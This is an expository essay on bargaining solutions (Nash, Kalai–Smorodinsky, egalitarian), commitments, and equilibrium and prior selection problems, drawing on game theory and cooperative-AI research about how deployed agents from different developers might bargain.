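# Choosing among bargaining solutions when agents can make commitments

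## Bargaining problems, their solutions, and commitments

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties could both gain from any of several agreements but disagree about which is best. House sales and wage negotiations are examples. Since 1950, economists have proposed a number of rules for choosing an agreement. Each has a reasonable claim to be fair, but they often pick different agreements. Bargainers can also strengthen their position by limiting their own options, as when a buyer makes it impossible to pay more than a certain sum. This raises the question of whether the ability to make commitments settles which agreement the parties reach, or only shifts their disagreement to which commitments to make.

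### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pictured two trucks full of dynamite meeting on a road with room for only one of them. One has to back up, and each driver would rather it were the other. Game theorists know this predicament as Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. With made-up payoffs (numbers for how much each player likes each outcome, player 1's first), it looks like this:

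| Chicken | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 dares | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is an equilibrium for player 1 to dare and player 2 to swerve, because player 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 if it swerved, and player 2's would fall from 1 to 0 if it dared. The reverse, in which player 2 dares and player 1 swerves, is also an equilibrium. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it dares, but if both dare, they crash. Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which equilibrium the players will play, or should play.

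Randomizing doesn't help the players much. Chicken has one more equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability one half. Each gets 1.5 on average, and they crash one time in four. Both would do better if both swerved for certain, but that isn't an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to swerve would rather dare.

The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar on paper and poses a different difficulty:

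| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. Each player would most like to defect alone, but the other would then be worse off than under mutual defection and so has no reason to agree. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only one of the four outcomes that both players prefer to the equilibrium.

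*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay about how advanced AI systems might bargain, calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a collective action problem and contrasts it with bargaining problems such as Chicken. In a collective action problem, the players agree on which outcome they want but lack a way to reach it. They can reach it with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side cooperates. Schelling made the same point about a game with this structure, noting that both players must be able to make enforceable promises if they move simultaneously. In Chicken, the players have not agreed on an outcome, so there is no agreed part for each to promise to do. The essay concludes that increasing capabilities should help agents with collective action problems but is not obviously guaranteed to eliminate bargaining problems.

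The contrast is right, but it depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma being so symmetric. Suppose the players can also agree to roll a die. They could both cooperate on four of the six faces and let player 1 defect alone on the other two, for average payoffs of 2.33 and 1.33. Both players still do better than under mutual defection, and the outcome is efficient. So the Prisoner's Dilemma also contains a bargaining problem, which people overlook because (2, 2) looks like such an obvious agreement, whereas no agreement looks as obvious when the payoffs are asymmetric.

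### What goes into a bargaining problem

The standard way to describe such situations comes from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, which keeps the payoffs and leaves out nearly everything else about a negotiation. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the procedure with a country that wants to join the European Union and negotiates over the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union in the meantime. An analyst lists the possible agreements, here the tariff rates, and the outcome if the talks fail, which is that the old tariff stays and the accession is off. The analyst then assigns each side a numerical payoff for every outcome and plots the pairs. This gives the set of payoff pairs that the two sides can reach by agreement, plus the disagreement point, which is the pair they receive if they do not agree.

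The disagreement point is the only outcome that either player can bring about alone, since any agreement needs both players' consent.

Nash illustrated his theory with a swap between Bill and Jack, who own various small objects and have no money. In the bargain the theory selects, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned to the objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, compared with 0 for both if they don't trade. Bill's gain can't be compared with Jack's, because Nash used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utilities, which represent a person's preferences among gambles. Multiplying all of Bill's utilities by ten would represent the same preferences.

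Two parties who can't settle on one of two deals may agree to draw lots, and their expected payoffs then lie on the straight line between the payoffs of the two deals. Theorists therefore usually assume that the set of reachable payoffs is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences and that the two are equally skilled, which are strong assumptions for most negotiations.

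In the running example from here on, two players can choose among three deals, with payoffs (0, 50), (60, 40) and (100, 0), where player 1's payoff comes first. They can also draw lots between deals, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The efficient frontier, the set of Pareto-efficient payoff pairs, then consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 50) to (60, 40) and the other from (60, 40) to (100, 0). For each unit player 2 gives up, player 1 gains six units along the first line and one unit along the second.

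### Three solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem. Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read such a rule. Nash meant his as a prediction of what rational bargainers would end up with. Others read a solution as advice, like the proposal of a good arbitrator. On either reading, the rule depends only on payoffs, so two negotiations with the same reachable payoffs and disagreement point have the same solution, even if different things are at stake. Some critics object to this.

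Reasonable rules are easy to invent, but William Thomson found in his survey of the field, excerpted in *Bargaining Solutions* (2011), that only three, with their variants, keep appearing in the literature. If u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs in an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, then their gains are u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂.

The **Nash solution** is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), among those that leave neither player worse off than disagreement. In the running example d₁ and d₂ are 0, so the product is u₁ × u₂. It rises along the frontier u₂ = 50 − u₁/6 from (0, 50) to (60, 40), then falls along u₂ = 100 − u₁. The maximum is therefore 2,400, at the corner (60, 40).

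The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** starts from the most that each player could hope for. Let a₁ be the highest payoff player 1 gets in any agreement that leaves player 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define a₂ likewise. The solution is the efficient agreement at which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 twice as much as player 2, because player 1 could get at most 100 and player 2 at most 50. On the frontier, this happens at (66.7, 33.3), where each player gets two thirds of its maximum. The players reach this point through a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the 60–40 deal and a 1/6 chance of the deal that gives player 1 everything. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives this solution from four axioms. Nash also derived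 his solution from four axioms, but not the same four.

The **egalitarian solution**, which Kıbrıs traces to a 1977 paper by Ehud Kalai, is the efficient agreement at which the players' gains are equal, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂. Setting 50 − u₁/6 equal to u₁ gives 300/7, or about 42.9, for each player. This agreement also requires a random draw, with a 5/7 chance of the 60–40 deal and a 2/7 chance of the deal in which player 1 gets nothing. Equal gains are meaningful only if the two players' units of payoff are comparable, which the other two solutions do not require.

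| Solution | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Sum | Fraction of largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | 67% and 67% |
| Nash | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% and 80% |
| Egalitarian | 42.9 | 42.9 | 85.7 | 43% and 86% |

Player 1 likes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution best and the egalitarian solution least, and player 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Each can sincerely argue that its favorite is fair. Player 1 can point out that it could have gained 100 but gets less than half of that under the egalitarian solution, while player 2 gets almost everything it could have had. Player 2 can answer that it sees no reason to take half as much as player 1 merely because player 1 had more to gain. Moving from the egalitarian to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 an extra 23.8 and takes only 9.5 from player 2. The higher total gives player 2 no reason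 to concede unless player 1 can compensate it, and the set of deals already includes any payment the players can make.

### A game of demands

Suppose each player acts on its theory by demanding its own share under one of the three solutions, without seeing the other's demand. If the pair of demands lies on or below the efficient frontier, the demands are jointly feasible and each player receives what it demanded. Otherwise, both get 0. Nash later studied a demand game in which the players may name any number. Limiting them to three demands keeps the table small, and the restriction isn't so artificial, because a bargaining solution is a principle on which a player can stand firm. Schelling observed that a negotiator can hardly stand firm on a wage of $2.07½ an hour, since nothing distinguishes it from $2.02¼, but can stand firm on a principle from which that figure follows.

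| | Player 2 demands 33.3 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Player 2 demands 40 (Nash) | Player 2 demands 42.9 (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 66.7 (Kalai–Smorodinsky)** | 66.7, 33.3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 60 (Nash)** | 60, 33.3 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 42.9 (egalitarian)** | 42.9, 33.3 | 42.9, 40 | 42.9, 42.9 |

The cells on the diagonal, where both players use the same solution, are all equilibria. When both use the Nash solution, player 1 gets 60 and player 2 gets 40. If player 1 raises its demand to 66.7, the two demands are incompatible and it gets 0. If it lowers its demand to 42.9, it gets only 42.9. Player 2 likewise gets 0 by asking for more and 33.3 by asking for less. In the other two diagonal cells, a player who deviates also gets either 0 by asking for more or a lower payoff by asking for less.

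No other cell is an equilibrium in which the players choose their demands with certainty. Below the diagonal, the demands leave part of the total unclaimed, so at least one player would want to ask for more. Above it, the demands are incompatible, and player 1 would rather lower its demand to what player 2's demand leaves over. The players end up in the top right corner if each demands what its favourite solution gives it. Both then get nothing, even though each demand is based on a respectable theory of fairness.

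Randomising does about as well here as in Chicken. In the equilibrium where each player mixes all three demands, player 1 averages 42.9 and player 2 averages 33.3. Each player could guarantee the same amount by always making its smallest demand, which is compatible with any demand the other makes.

So equilibrium rules out mismatched demands but doesn't determine which matching pair to play. Letting the players name any number makes the problem worse, since every point on the frontier is then an equilibrium. If player 2 is going to demand 20, for example, the best player 1 can do is demand 80, and vice versa. Being cleverer doesn't obviously help either. Schelling described a regress between two clever bargainers, in which one should concede because the other won't, and the other won't because it expects the first to concede. He wrote that "there is no resting place", because for any agreement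 in the range, at least one party would have settled for less, and the other party knows it.

If both players were known to use the Nash solution, they would always agree on (60, 40). But they would first have to agree to use it, and player 1 would prefer a different solution.

### Binding oneself

Schelling escaped the regress by looking at tactics, above all commitment, by which he meant permanently giving up some of one's own freedom of choice. An *unconditional commitment* is a binding choice of demand that does not depend on what the other player does. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, and he can prove it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale will accept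 that price. In the running example, player 1 could bind itself to demand 66.7 and show player 2 the proof before player 2 chooses. Player 2's best reply is then 33.3, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But player 2 could have bound itself to 42.9 first, which would have given the egalitarian solution. If both bind themselves to these demands at the same time, they end up in the corner where both get nothing.

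A *conditional commitment* is a binding rule that makes one's action depend on the other player's commitment or on later information. In matched giving, for example, two donors each pledge a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other gives the same. Schelling noted that these pledges have to be binding, because whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money. In another of his small games, one player gains nothing by committing to a single move but gets its way by committing to answer an unwelcome move with one that hurts both players. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues likewise observe in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* that players who gain by committing to a fixed strategy may gain further by making their commitments depend on those of others. The most exact version of a conditional commitment is a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that reads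 the other's program before it acts.

In 1956 Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Most of the methods they try are ambiguous or unreliable, so in practice bargaining depended largely on who could commit at all and how convincingly. Software may change that, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* considers it plausible that advanced AI systems will be able to make credible conditional commitments. Suppose the two players in the running example can commit to either a fixed demand or a conditional rule, and that making the commitment doesn't itself reduce their payoffs. Player 1 still wants (66.7, 33.3) and player 2 still wants (42.9, 42.9). A player must choose a particular number for a fixed demand, or choose which of the other side's demands a conditional rule will accept. Do commitments settle the choice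 between the solutions, or does each player already have to make that choice when deciding what to commit to?

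## Is the disagreement about the facts or about the division?

A player needs a description of the bargaining problem, and a bargaining solution to apply to it, to work out what to demand. Two players can disagree about either. Evidence can settle a disagreement about the problem, but it won't settle one between players who agree on every payoff and use different solutions.

### Two causes of the same failure

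Suppose both players in the running example use the Nash solution, but player 1 believes that someone else will make it an offer worth 40 if the talks fail. Player 1 therefore puts the disagreement point at (40, 0). Player 2 doesn't believe in the outside offer and puts it at (0, 0). Player 1 maximises (u₁ − 40) × u₂, which is 900 at its maximum, (70, 30), and 800 at the corner, (60, 40). So player 1 demands 70, while player 2 demands 40 as before. These demands add up to 110, and no deal gives the players more than 100 in total, so the talks fail.

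Now suppose they agree that there is no outside offer, but player 1 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and player 2 the egalitarian one. They demand 66.7 and 42.9, and the talks fail again.

The two failures look much alike from outside. In both, player 1 demands about 70 and player 2 about 40, which together is about 10 too much. An onlooker couldn't tell the failures apart even from the exact figures, because two players who both use the Nash solution would also demand 66.7 and 42.9 if player 1 believed it had an outside offer worth 33.3 and player 2 believed instead that it had one worth 35.7.

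Evidence can settle a disagreement about the facts. If the players disagree about player 1's outside offer, player 1 can show the offer in writing, and both players then calculate (70, 30). If player 1 turns out to be wrong about the offer, both calculate (60, 40). Evidence won't help two players who already agree on all the payoffs but use different solutions. One of them has to change its solution or accept a deal that its solution doesn't pick.

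We can tell the cases apart by asking both players what they would demand if the disagreement point were (0, 0). The two Nash players answer 60 and 40, which are compatible, so their disagreement must have been about the facts. The other pair repeat 66.7 and 42.9, which are still incompatible, so they disagree about the division. The test works better on a program that calculates its demand from an explicit description of the problem than on a human negotiator, who can misstate the answer. Anyone who can run the program can change the description and see what it demands.

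Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, isolate disagreement over solutions by assuming that each player fully knows the other's payoffs. In one of their games, two people want to go to a concert together and get nothing if they go to different ones. Bach gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach has the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever does worst. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. Each of these choices is best under a different *welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome by the payoffs of everyone involved. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers independently train their systems on inconsistent welfare functions.

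### Equilibrium selection and prior selection

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, made a related distinction for AI developers. He imagines several developers, called principals, who each deploy an agent at the same time and let it act for them from then on. Each agent is a learning algorithm that chooses its next action based on everything it has observed so far. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal wants, so any failure must come from how the agents interact. The principals are playing a game in which each move is a choice of agent. Ideally, their agents would jointly maximize a welfare function that all the principals accept. They would also be in equilibrium, so that no principal could gain by deploying a different agent.

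The equilibrium selection problem is that this game has many equilibria. Clifton illustrates it with an endlessly repeated game of Chicken with lopsided payoffs. If the players take turns daring, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. They can also get about 0.9 each if player 2 dares twelve times for every seven times player 1 does. Or player 2 might hold out for more because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. All of these can be equilibria, because the agents can threaten long punishments for departing from the plan. An agent built for one plan may do very badly against an agent built for another.

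Agreeing on a welfare function would help the principals, but several pairs of agents may score equally well on it. In ordinary Chicken, a player who dares alone gets 3 and the other gets 1, both get 2 if they both swerve, and both get 0 if they crash. If player 1 dares in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds, each averages 2. The reverse schedule gives the same averages, so a welfare function that looks only at average payoffs can't choose between them. But if each principal builds its agent to dare first, the agents crash in every odd round and both swerve in every even one, for an average of 1. The running example is simpler because each solution picks a single pair of demands.

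The prior selection problem concerns agents' priors, the beliefs they have before seeing the evidence. Agents usually have private information, for instance about their own payoffs or capabilities, and game theorists normally assume that everyone starts from the same prior about it. Clifton sees no reason to expect this of agents from different developers.

In his example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from another called Target, which doesn't know whether Threatener has really committed itself to carrying out its threat. For illustration, suppose Target loses 20 if it gives in, 100 if the threat is carried out, and nothing if it refuses and Threatener is bluffing. Target should then give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. A Threatener that can commit will do so if it expects Target to give in. Suppose Threatener thinks Target puts the chance at 30%,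 but Target actually puts it at 10%. Then Threatener commits, Target refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This can't happen if both use the same figure, because Target gives in if it is above 20%, and Threatener doesn't make the threat if it is below 20%.

A welfare function doesn't help here, because it ranks payoffs but doesn't determine which payoffs to expect. The two Nash players who disagreed about the outside offer already had the same welfare function, the product of their gains.

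Clifton thinks it makes sense to talk of choosing a prior, even though people don't choose what to believe, because many priors may be reasonable, especially for an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. He adds that the difficulty extends beyond priors, because agents may model their situation as different games.

The players also prefer different common priors. In the threat example, Target would like the common figure to be 10% and Threatener would like it to be 30%. Clifton points out that if the agents reported their probabilities and averaged them, Target would want to understate its own. A dispute over the common prior is therefore partly a dispute over the division, even though it looks like a dispute over the facts.

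Agents can also fail without any such conflict over the prior. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021), which proposes that agents agree on a model before they bargain, describes two agents playing Chicken under the same rule. Each plays its part in the equilibrium with the higher total payoff, but sees the payoffs with a random error that determines which equilibrium looks better to it. As a result, they both dare a quarter of the time. The errors might arise because the agents estimate a model in different ways, perhaps even from the same data.

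### Is it all ignorance about the other player?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the distinction in a discussion partly collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*. He argued that both selection problems arise only when agents don't know who their partner is. If the principals can coordinate their agents completely, he reasoned, they might as well deploy a single agent, and if even one of two agents knows its partner, the outcome should be fairly good. He preferred to call the problem ignorance about one's partner, because he thought talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that depend on optimal behaviour and would fail in practice.

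Clifton agreed that what an agent should do depends on its partner, but replied that the principals can coordinate on the features of their agents that matter for bargaining, so that the agents know whom they face. He also said he knew of no good notion of optimal behaviour that is independent of the other players, so something has to select among the equilibria.

They also discussed whether an agent could have accurate beliefs about its partner. Shah thought the two agents couldn't both have them, because A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A, and so on. Clifton, following another commenter, Michael Dennis, answered that standard game theory stops this regress by specifying a common prior. Someone then has to choose that prior, which is the prior selection problem again.

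Shah's point holds in the running example as long as one player knows the other's demand and can still adjust its own. If player 1 learns that player 2 will certainly demand 42.9, it should demand 42.9 too, and they reach the egalitarian solution. But this knowledge doesn't determine who should adjust. If each learns what the other was planning to demand and adjusts to it, player 1 asks for 42.9 and player 2 for 33.3, and part of the gain goes unclaimed. If both have already committed to their original demands, they get nothing, however much they know about each other. Player 1 also gives up 23.8 if it is the one who learns and adjusts, so it has a reason to commit before it learns anything. Finding out more about one's partner is therefore good advice, but the players still have to choose a solution.

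### What past behaviour leaves open

Player 1's past demands may not be enough for player 2 to work out which bargaining solution player 1 uses. Suppose player 1 has faced this same problem many times and has always demanded 70. A Nash player or an egalitarian player would do that with an outside offer worth 40, and a Kalai–Smorodinsky player would do it with an offer worth about 17.4. Now both players learn that the outside offer is gone. The Nash player will lower its demand to 60, the egalitarian player to 42.9 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky player to 66.7. Player 2 should ask for 40, 42.9 or 33.3 respectively, but it can't tell from the record which type it faces. If it asks for 42.9 and is facing either of the other two types, it gets nothing.

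Statisticians call a model unidentifiable if some other model predicts exactly the same observations. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In experiments, people often reject small offers. They may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or they may want a reputation that will get them better offers later.

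In Clifton's model, the responder regards any offer below 0.4 of the pot as unfair. It accepts such an offer only if the offer exceeds F + I, where F is how much the responder minds unfairness and I is what it expects to gain later by refusing. A model in which F is 0.15 and I is 0.05 therefore makes the same predictions as a reputation model in which F is 0.05 and I is 0.15. In both, the responder accepts offers above 0.2 and rejects offers below it. Since the two models fit every observation equally well, a proposer who starts 90% confident in the reputation model will still be 90% confident after a million rounds.

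The difference matters once the two play a round that both know is the last. I drops out of the responder's threshold, which is now 0.15 or 0.05. The proposer can make the safe offer, just above 0.15, and keep about 0.85. Or it can offer just above 0.05 and keep about 0.95 if the responder accepts. At 90% confidence, the lower offer is worth 0.855, so the proposer makes it. If the responder in fact minds unfairness, it refuses and both get nothing. Clifton admits that he chose the prior to produce a bad outcome, and a proposer less than about 89% confident would have made the safe offer. But the example does establish that more data of the same kind can't correct the mistake.

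Clifton expects this to be worse among strategic agents than in ordinary attempts to infer someone's preferences. There are more models to consider, because each agent's behaviour depends on its model of the others. Agents may also hide their private information. For example, a player with no outside offer has a reason to act as if it had a good one.

Work on inferring payoffs from play supports the general point. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) notes that even someone who observes equilibrium behaviour exactly can't deduce the payoffs, because a game in which every payoff is zero would explain any behaviour. The paper therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit, but even that can be impossible from samples. Suppose player 2 always makes the same move and player 1 always answers with its second option. This shows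 only that the second option is at least as good for player 1 as the first. But if player 1 picks the first option once in a million rounds, and the two are in exact equilibrium, the options must be equally good for player 1. An observer would need an enormous sample to tell these cases apart, although they imply very different sets of payoffs.

Analysts usually narrow the possibilities by adding assumptions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes an approach that treats players' choices as noisy, which gives the game a unique equilibrium and makes its payoffs easier to recover. But this assumption partly takes the place of a prior, and two players who assume different kinds of noise can still infer different payoffs from the same record.

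A more promising approach is to intervene instead of only observing. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an outside party learns about the players by offering payments that depend on what they do. Because payments change the game, they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior in the original game. However, this method requires someone able to pay, and the paper covers only agents that learn from experience to do about as well as the best fixed action would have done. A bargainer that behaves misleadingly because it knows it is being studied would be harder to learn about.

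Two players who see the same evidence may still disagree. The usual argument for a common prior is that people who watch the same signals for long enough will converge on the truth, whatever they first believed. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show how much this depends on knowing what the signals mean. In their example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people see a long series of signals, each either a or b. If both are certain that a is more common than b in state A and less common than b in state B, they can learn the state from the long-run frequency of a. If they allow some chance that the signals work differently, the same frequency may fit both states. For example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may conclude that it has a secret weapons programme, but if they find residue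 everywhere, they will begin to doubt their instruments.

Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that, for every model in which the signals have a known meaning, an arbitrarily small doubt about that meaning can leave both people almost sure they will end up with substantially different beliefs. The result depends on the kind of doubt. Under some further conditions, agreement survives if the probability of surprising signal frequencies falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. The two people's beliefs can also stay very close for long stretches before they diverge, and bargainers with a deadline may care more about those stretches than about where their beliefs end up.

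### How the facts change what is at stake

The running example also shows that the two kinds of disagreement affect each other. If the outside offer is real, the solutions come out as follows:

| Solution | No outside offer, disagreement point (0, 0) | Outside offer, disagreement point (40, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7, 33.3 | 74.8, 25.2 |
| Nash | 60, 40 | 70, 30 |
| Egalitarian | 42.9, 42.9 | 70, 30 |

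With the outside offer, the Nash and egalitarian solutions coincide. Player 1 is sure of 40, which leaves 60 to share, and in this part of the frontier each unit that one player gives up is worth one unit to the other. Both solutions therefore split the 60 equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still favours player 1, whose largest possible gain is 60 against 43.3 for player 2. But the choice of solution now changes player 1's payoff by only 4.8, compared with 23.8 when there is no outside offer. Two players who disagree over whether to use the Nash or egalitarian solution should check the facts first, since both solutions may give the same division. A test that asks players for hypothetical demands should also use more than one disagreement point, because Nash and egalitarian players would make the same demands at (40, 0).

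The choice of solution also determines how much the facts matter. The outside offer raises player 1's share by 8.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by 10 under the Nash solution and by 27.1 under the egalitarian solution. Player 1 could gain the same amounts by inventing the offer, if player 2 believed it. So player 2 has the most reason to doubt player 1's claims about its alternatives if player 2 insists on the egalitarian solution.

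Morrow (1994) concluded in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* that problems of distribution and information interfere with each other, and that arrangements to cooperate can solve one of them but not both. The outside offer shows how this interference can arise. Player 1 has a reason to lie about the offer only because the division depends on it, and player 2 may therefore reject even a true claim. Proof that player 2 can check, such as a written offer, avoids this problem and leaves the players to argue only about which solution to use.

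## Choosing a solution: arguments for Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal gains

Once the players agree on the facts, they still have to decide whether player 1 gets 66.7, 60 or 42.9. Some arguments for a particular solution start from axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should have. Others use a model of how people bargain to work out what outcome self-interested players would reach, without appealing to fairness. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950, published in a journal in 1953) argues for the Nash solution in both ways.

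### What each solution gives up

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share three axioms. The agreement must be efficient. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the players must get the same payoff. Changing the units of one player's payoffs must not change the agreement (scale invariance).

Nash added independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice stay the same if other deals drop out but the chosen one remains available. His four axioms lead to (60, 40) in the running example as follows. Scale invariance lets us multiply player 1's payoffs by two thirds, which turns the three deals into (0, 50), (40, 40) and (66.7, 0). None of these adds up to more than 80, so they are all contained in a larger problem where the players can divide 80 in any way they like. That problem is symmetric, so each player must get 40. By independence of irrelevant alternatives,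 (40, 40) must still be the choice when we remove the deals that aren't actually available. In the original units, that is (60, 40).

Player 1 can reasonably object to the imaginary problem, in which either player could get the whole 80. In the real problem, player 1 could get up to 66.7 in the new units and player 2 only 50, but the axiom requires the players to ignore this difference.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with one about monotonicity. Suppose the players discover a fourth deal, worth (80, 35). The old deals remain available, and neither player's highest payoff changes. The Nash solution moves to the new deal, whose product is 2,800, so player 2 drops from 40 to 35. If player 2 expected this, they would keep quiet about the discovery. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both players gain, moving from (66.7, 33.3) to (73.3, 36.7).

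But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on deals that nobody signs. Suppose the third deal gives (70, 30) instead of (100, 0). The players could still reach (66.7, 33.3) with a lottery, but the solution is now (56.8, 40.5). Player 1 loses about 10 because a deal that would have given player 2 nothing is no longer available.

The egalitarian solution gives each player 42.9 in all these versions, and adding new deals never hurts anyone under it. However, it is not scale invariant. If player 1 halves all its reported payoffs, the deals become (0, 50), (30, 40) and (50, 0), and equal gains are 33.3 each. That is 66.7 in player 1's old units, so player 1 has obtained the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement just by rescaling its payoffs. Equal gains therefore suit payoffs with a common measure that both sides can check, such as money. They can also be wasteful: if the only deal on offer pays (100, 10),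 player 1 must discard 90 to make the gains equal.

Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, define these properties formally. The solutions compare as follows:

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of payoff make no difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losing unchosen deals makes no difference | Yes | No | Yes |
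| New deals never hurt a player whose partner's highest payoff stays the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| New deals never hurt anyone | No | No | Yes |

All three solutions equalise gains at some exchange rate, even those that don't compare the players' units. The egalitarian solution equates one unit of player 1's payoff with one unit of player 2's. In the running example, one unit of player 1's payoff equals two thirds of a unit of player 2's under the Nash solution and half a unit under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian rate comes from outside the problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rate comes from the players' highest payoffs, and the Nash rate is the one at which equal gains also produce the highest total. *Behavioural Economics* similarly treats the Nash solution as a generalisation of equal gains to frontiers that aren't straight.

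The axioms clarify the dispute but don't settle it, because player 1 can reject independence of irrelevant alternatives and player 2 can reject scale invariance without either being inconsistent.

### Uncertainty in the demand game

The demand game has so many equilibria because asking for slightly more turns a certain deal into certain failure. Nash's second argument removes this abrupt change by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let p(x, y) be the probability that demands of x and y are compatible, which is close to 1 inside the expected frontier and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. Player 1 gets x × p on average, and player 2 gets y × p.

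Each player keeps raising its demand until asking for 1% more would lower its chance of a deal by the same proportion. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky demands, 66.7 and 33.3, the players are on the part of the frontier where demands can't total more than about 100. Asking for 1% more adds 0.67 to the total if player 1 does it, but only 0.33 if player 2 does. The increase is therefore twice as risky for player 1, so player 2 raises its demand and player 1 lowers its own. At the egalitarian demands, a 1% increase is six times as risky for player 2, so the demands move in the opposite direction. They settle only at the corner, (60, 40).

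A short proof also shows that a suitable equilibrium exists. The demands x and y that maximise x × y × p(x, y) are an equilibrium because, with y fixed, x also maximises player 1's expected payoff, x × p(x, y), and the same holds for player 2. As the uncertainty shrinks, p approaches 1 inside the frontier and 0 outside, so these demands approach the feasible payoffs with the highest product, which are the Nash solution.

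The argument works only if the probability of a deal falls smoothly as demands rise. Suppose the true frontier is equally likely to lie anywhere from 5% inside to 5% outside the expected one. Demands of 63.3 and 31.7, which are 95% of the Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs, are then certain to be compatible. Asking for 1% more would reduce the chance of a deal by about 6% for player 1 and about 3% for player 2, so neither would change its demand. Demands of 40.7 each, or 95% of the egalitarian payoffs, are also an equilibrium. The Nash solution survives every way of adding a little uncertainty, whereas the others survive only some. This helps a player who knows nothing about the uncertainty much more than one who knows what form it takes.

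Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, derives a different solution from a different kind of uncertainty. In this model, the players know exactly what is feasible but can back down from their demands at a cost, which rises the further they retreat. If their demands are incompatible, the players simultaneously choose whether to stick to their own demand or accept what the other's demand leaves over. If both stick, they get nothing.

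Suppose two players are dividing a pie of size 1, and a player who backs down incurs a penalty equal to the amount it concedes. If player 1 demands 0.8, leaving 0.2 for player 2, player 2 can demand 0.5 instead. Player 2 will then hold firm, because retreating to 0.2 would incur a penalty of 0.3 and leave it with −0.1, which is worse than no deal. Player 1 will give in, because accepting 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3 still leaves it with 0.2. The player with the smaller share has less to lose, so a fairly modest demand is enough to make its own retreat unattractive.

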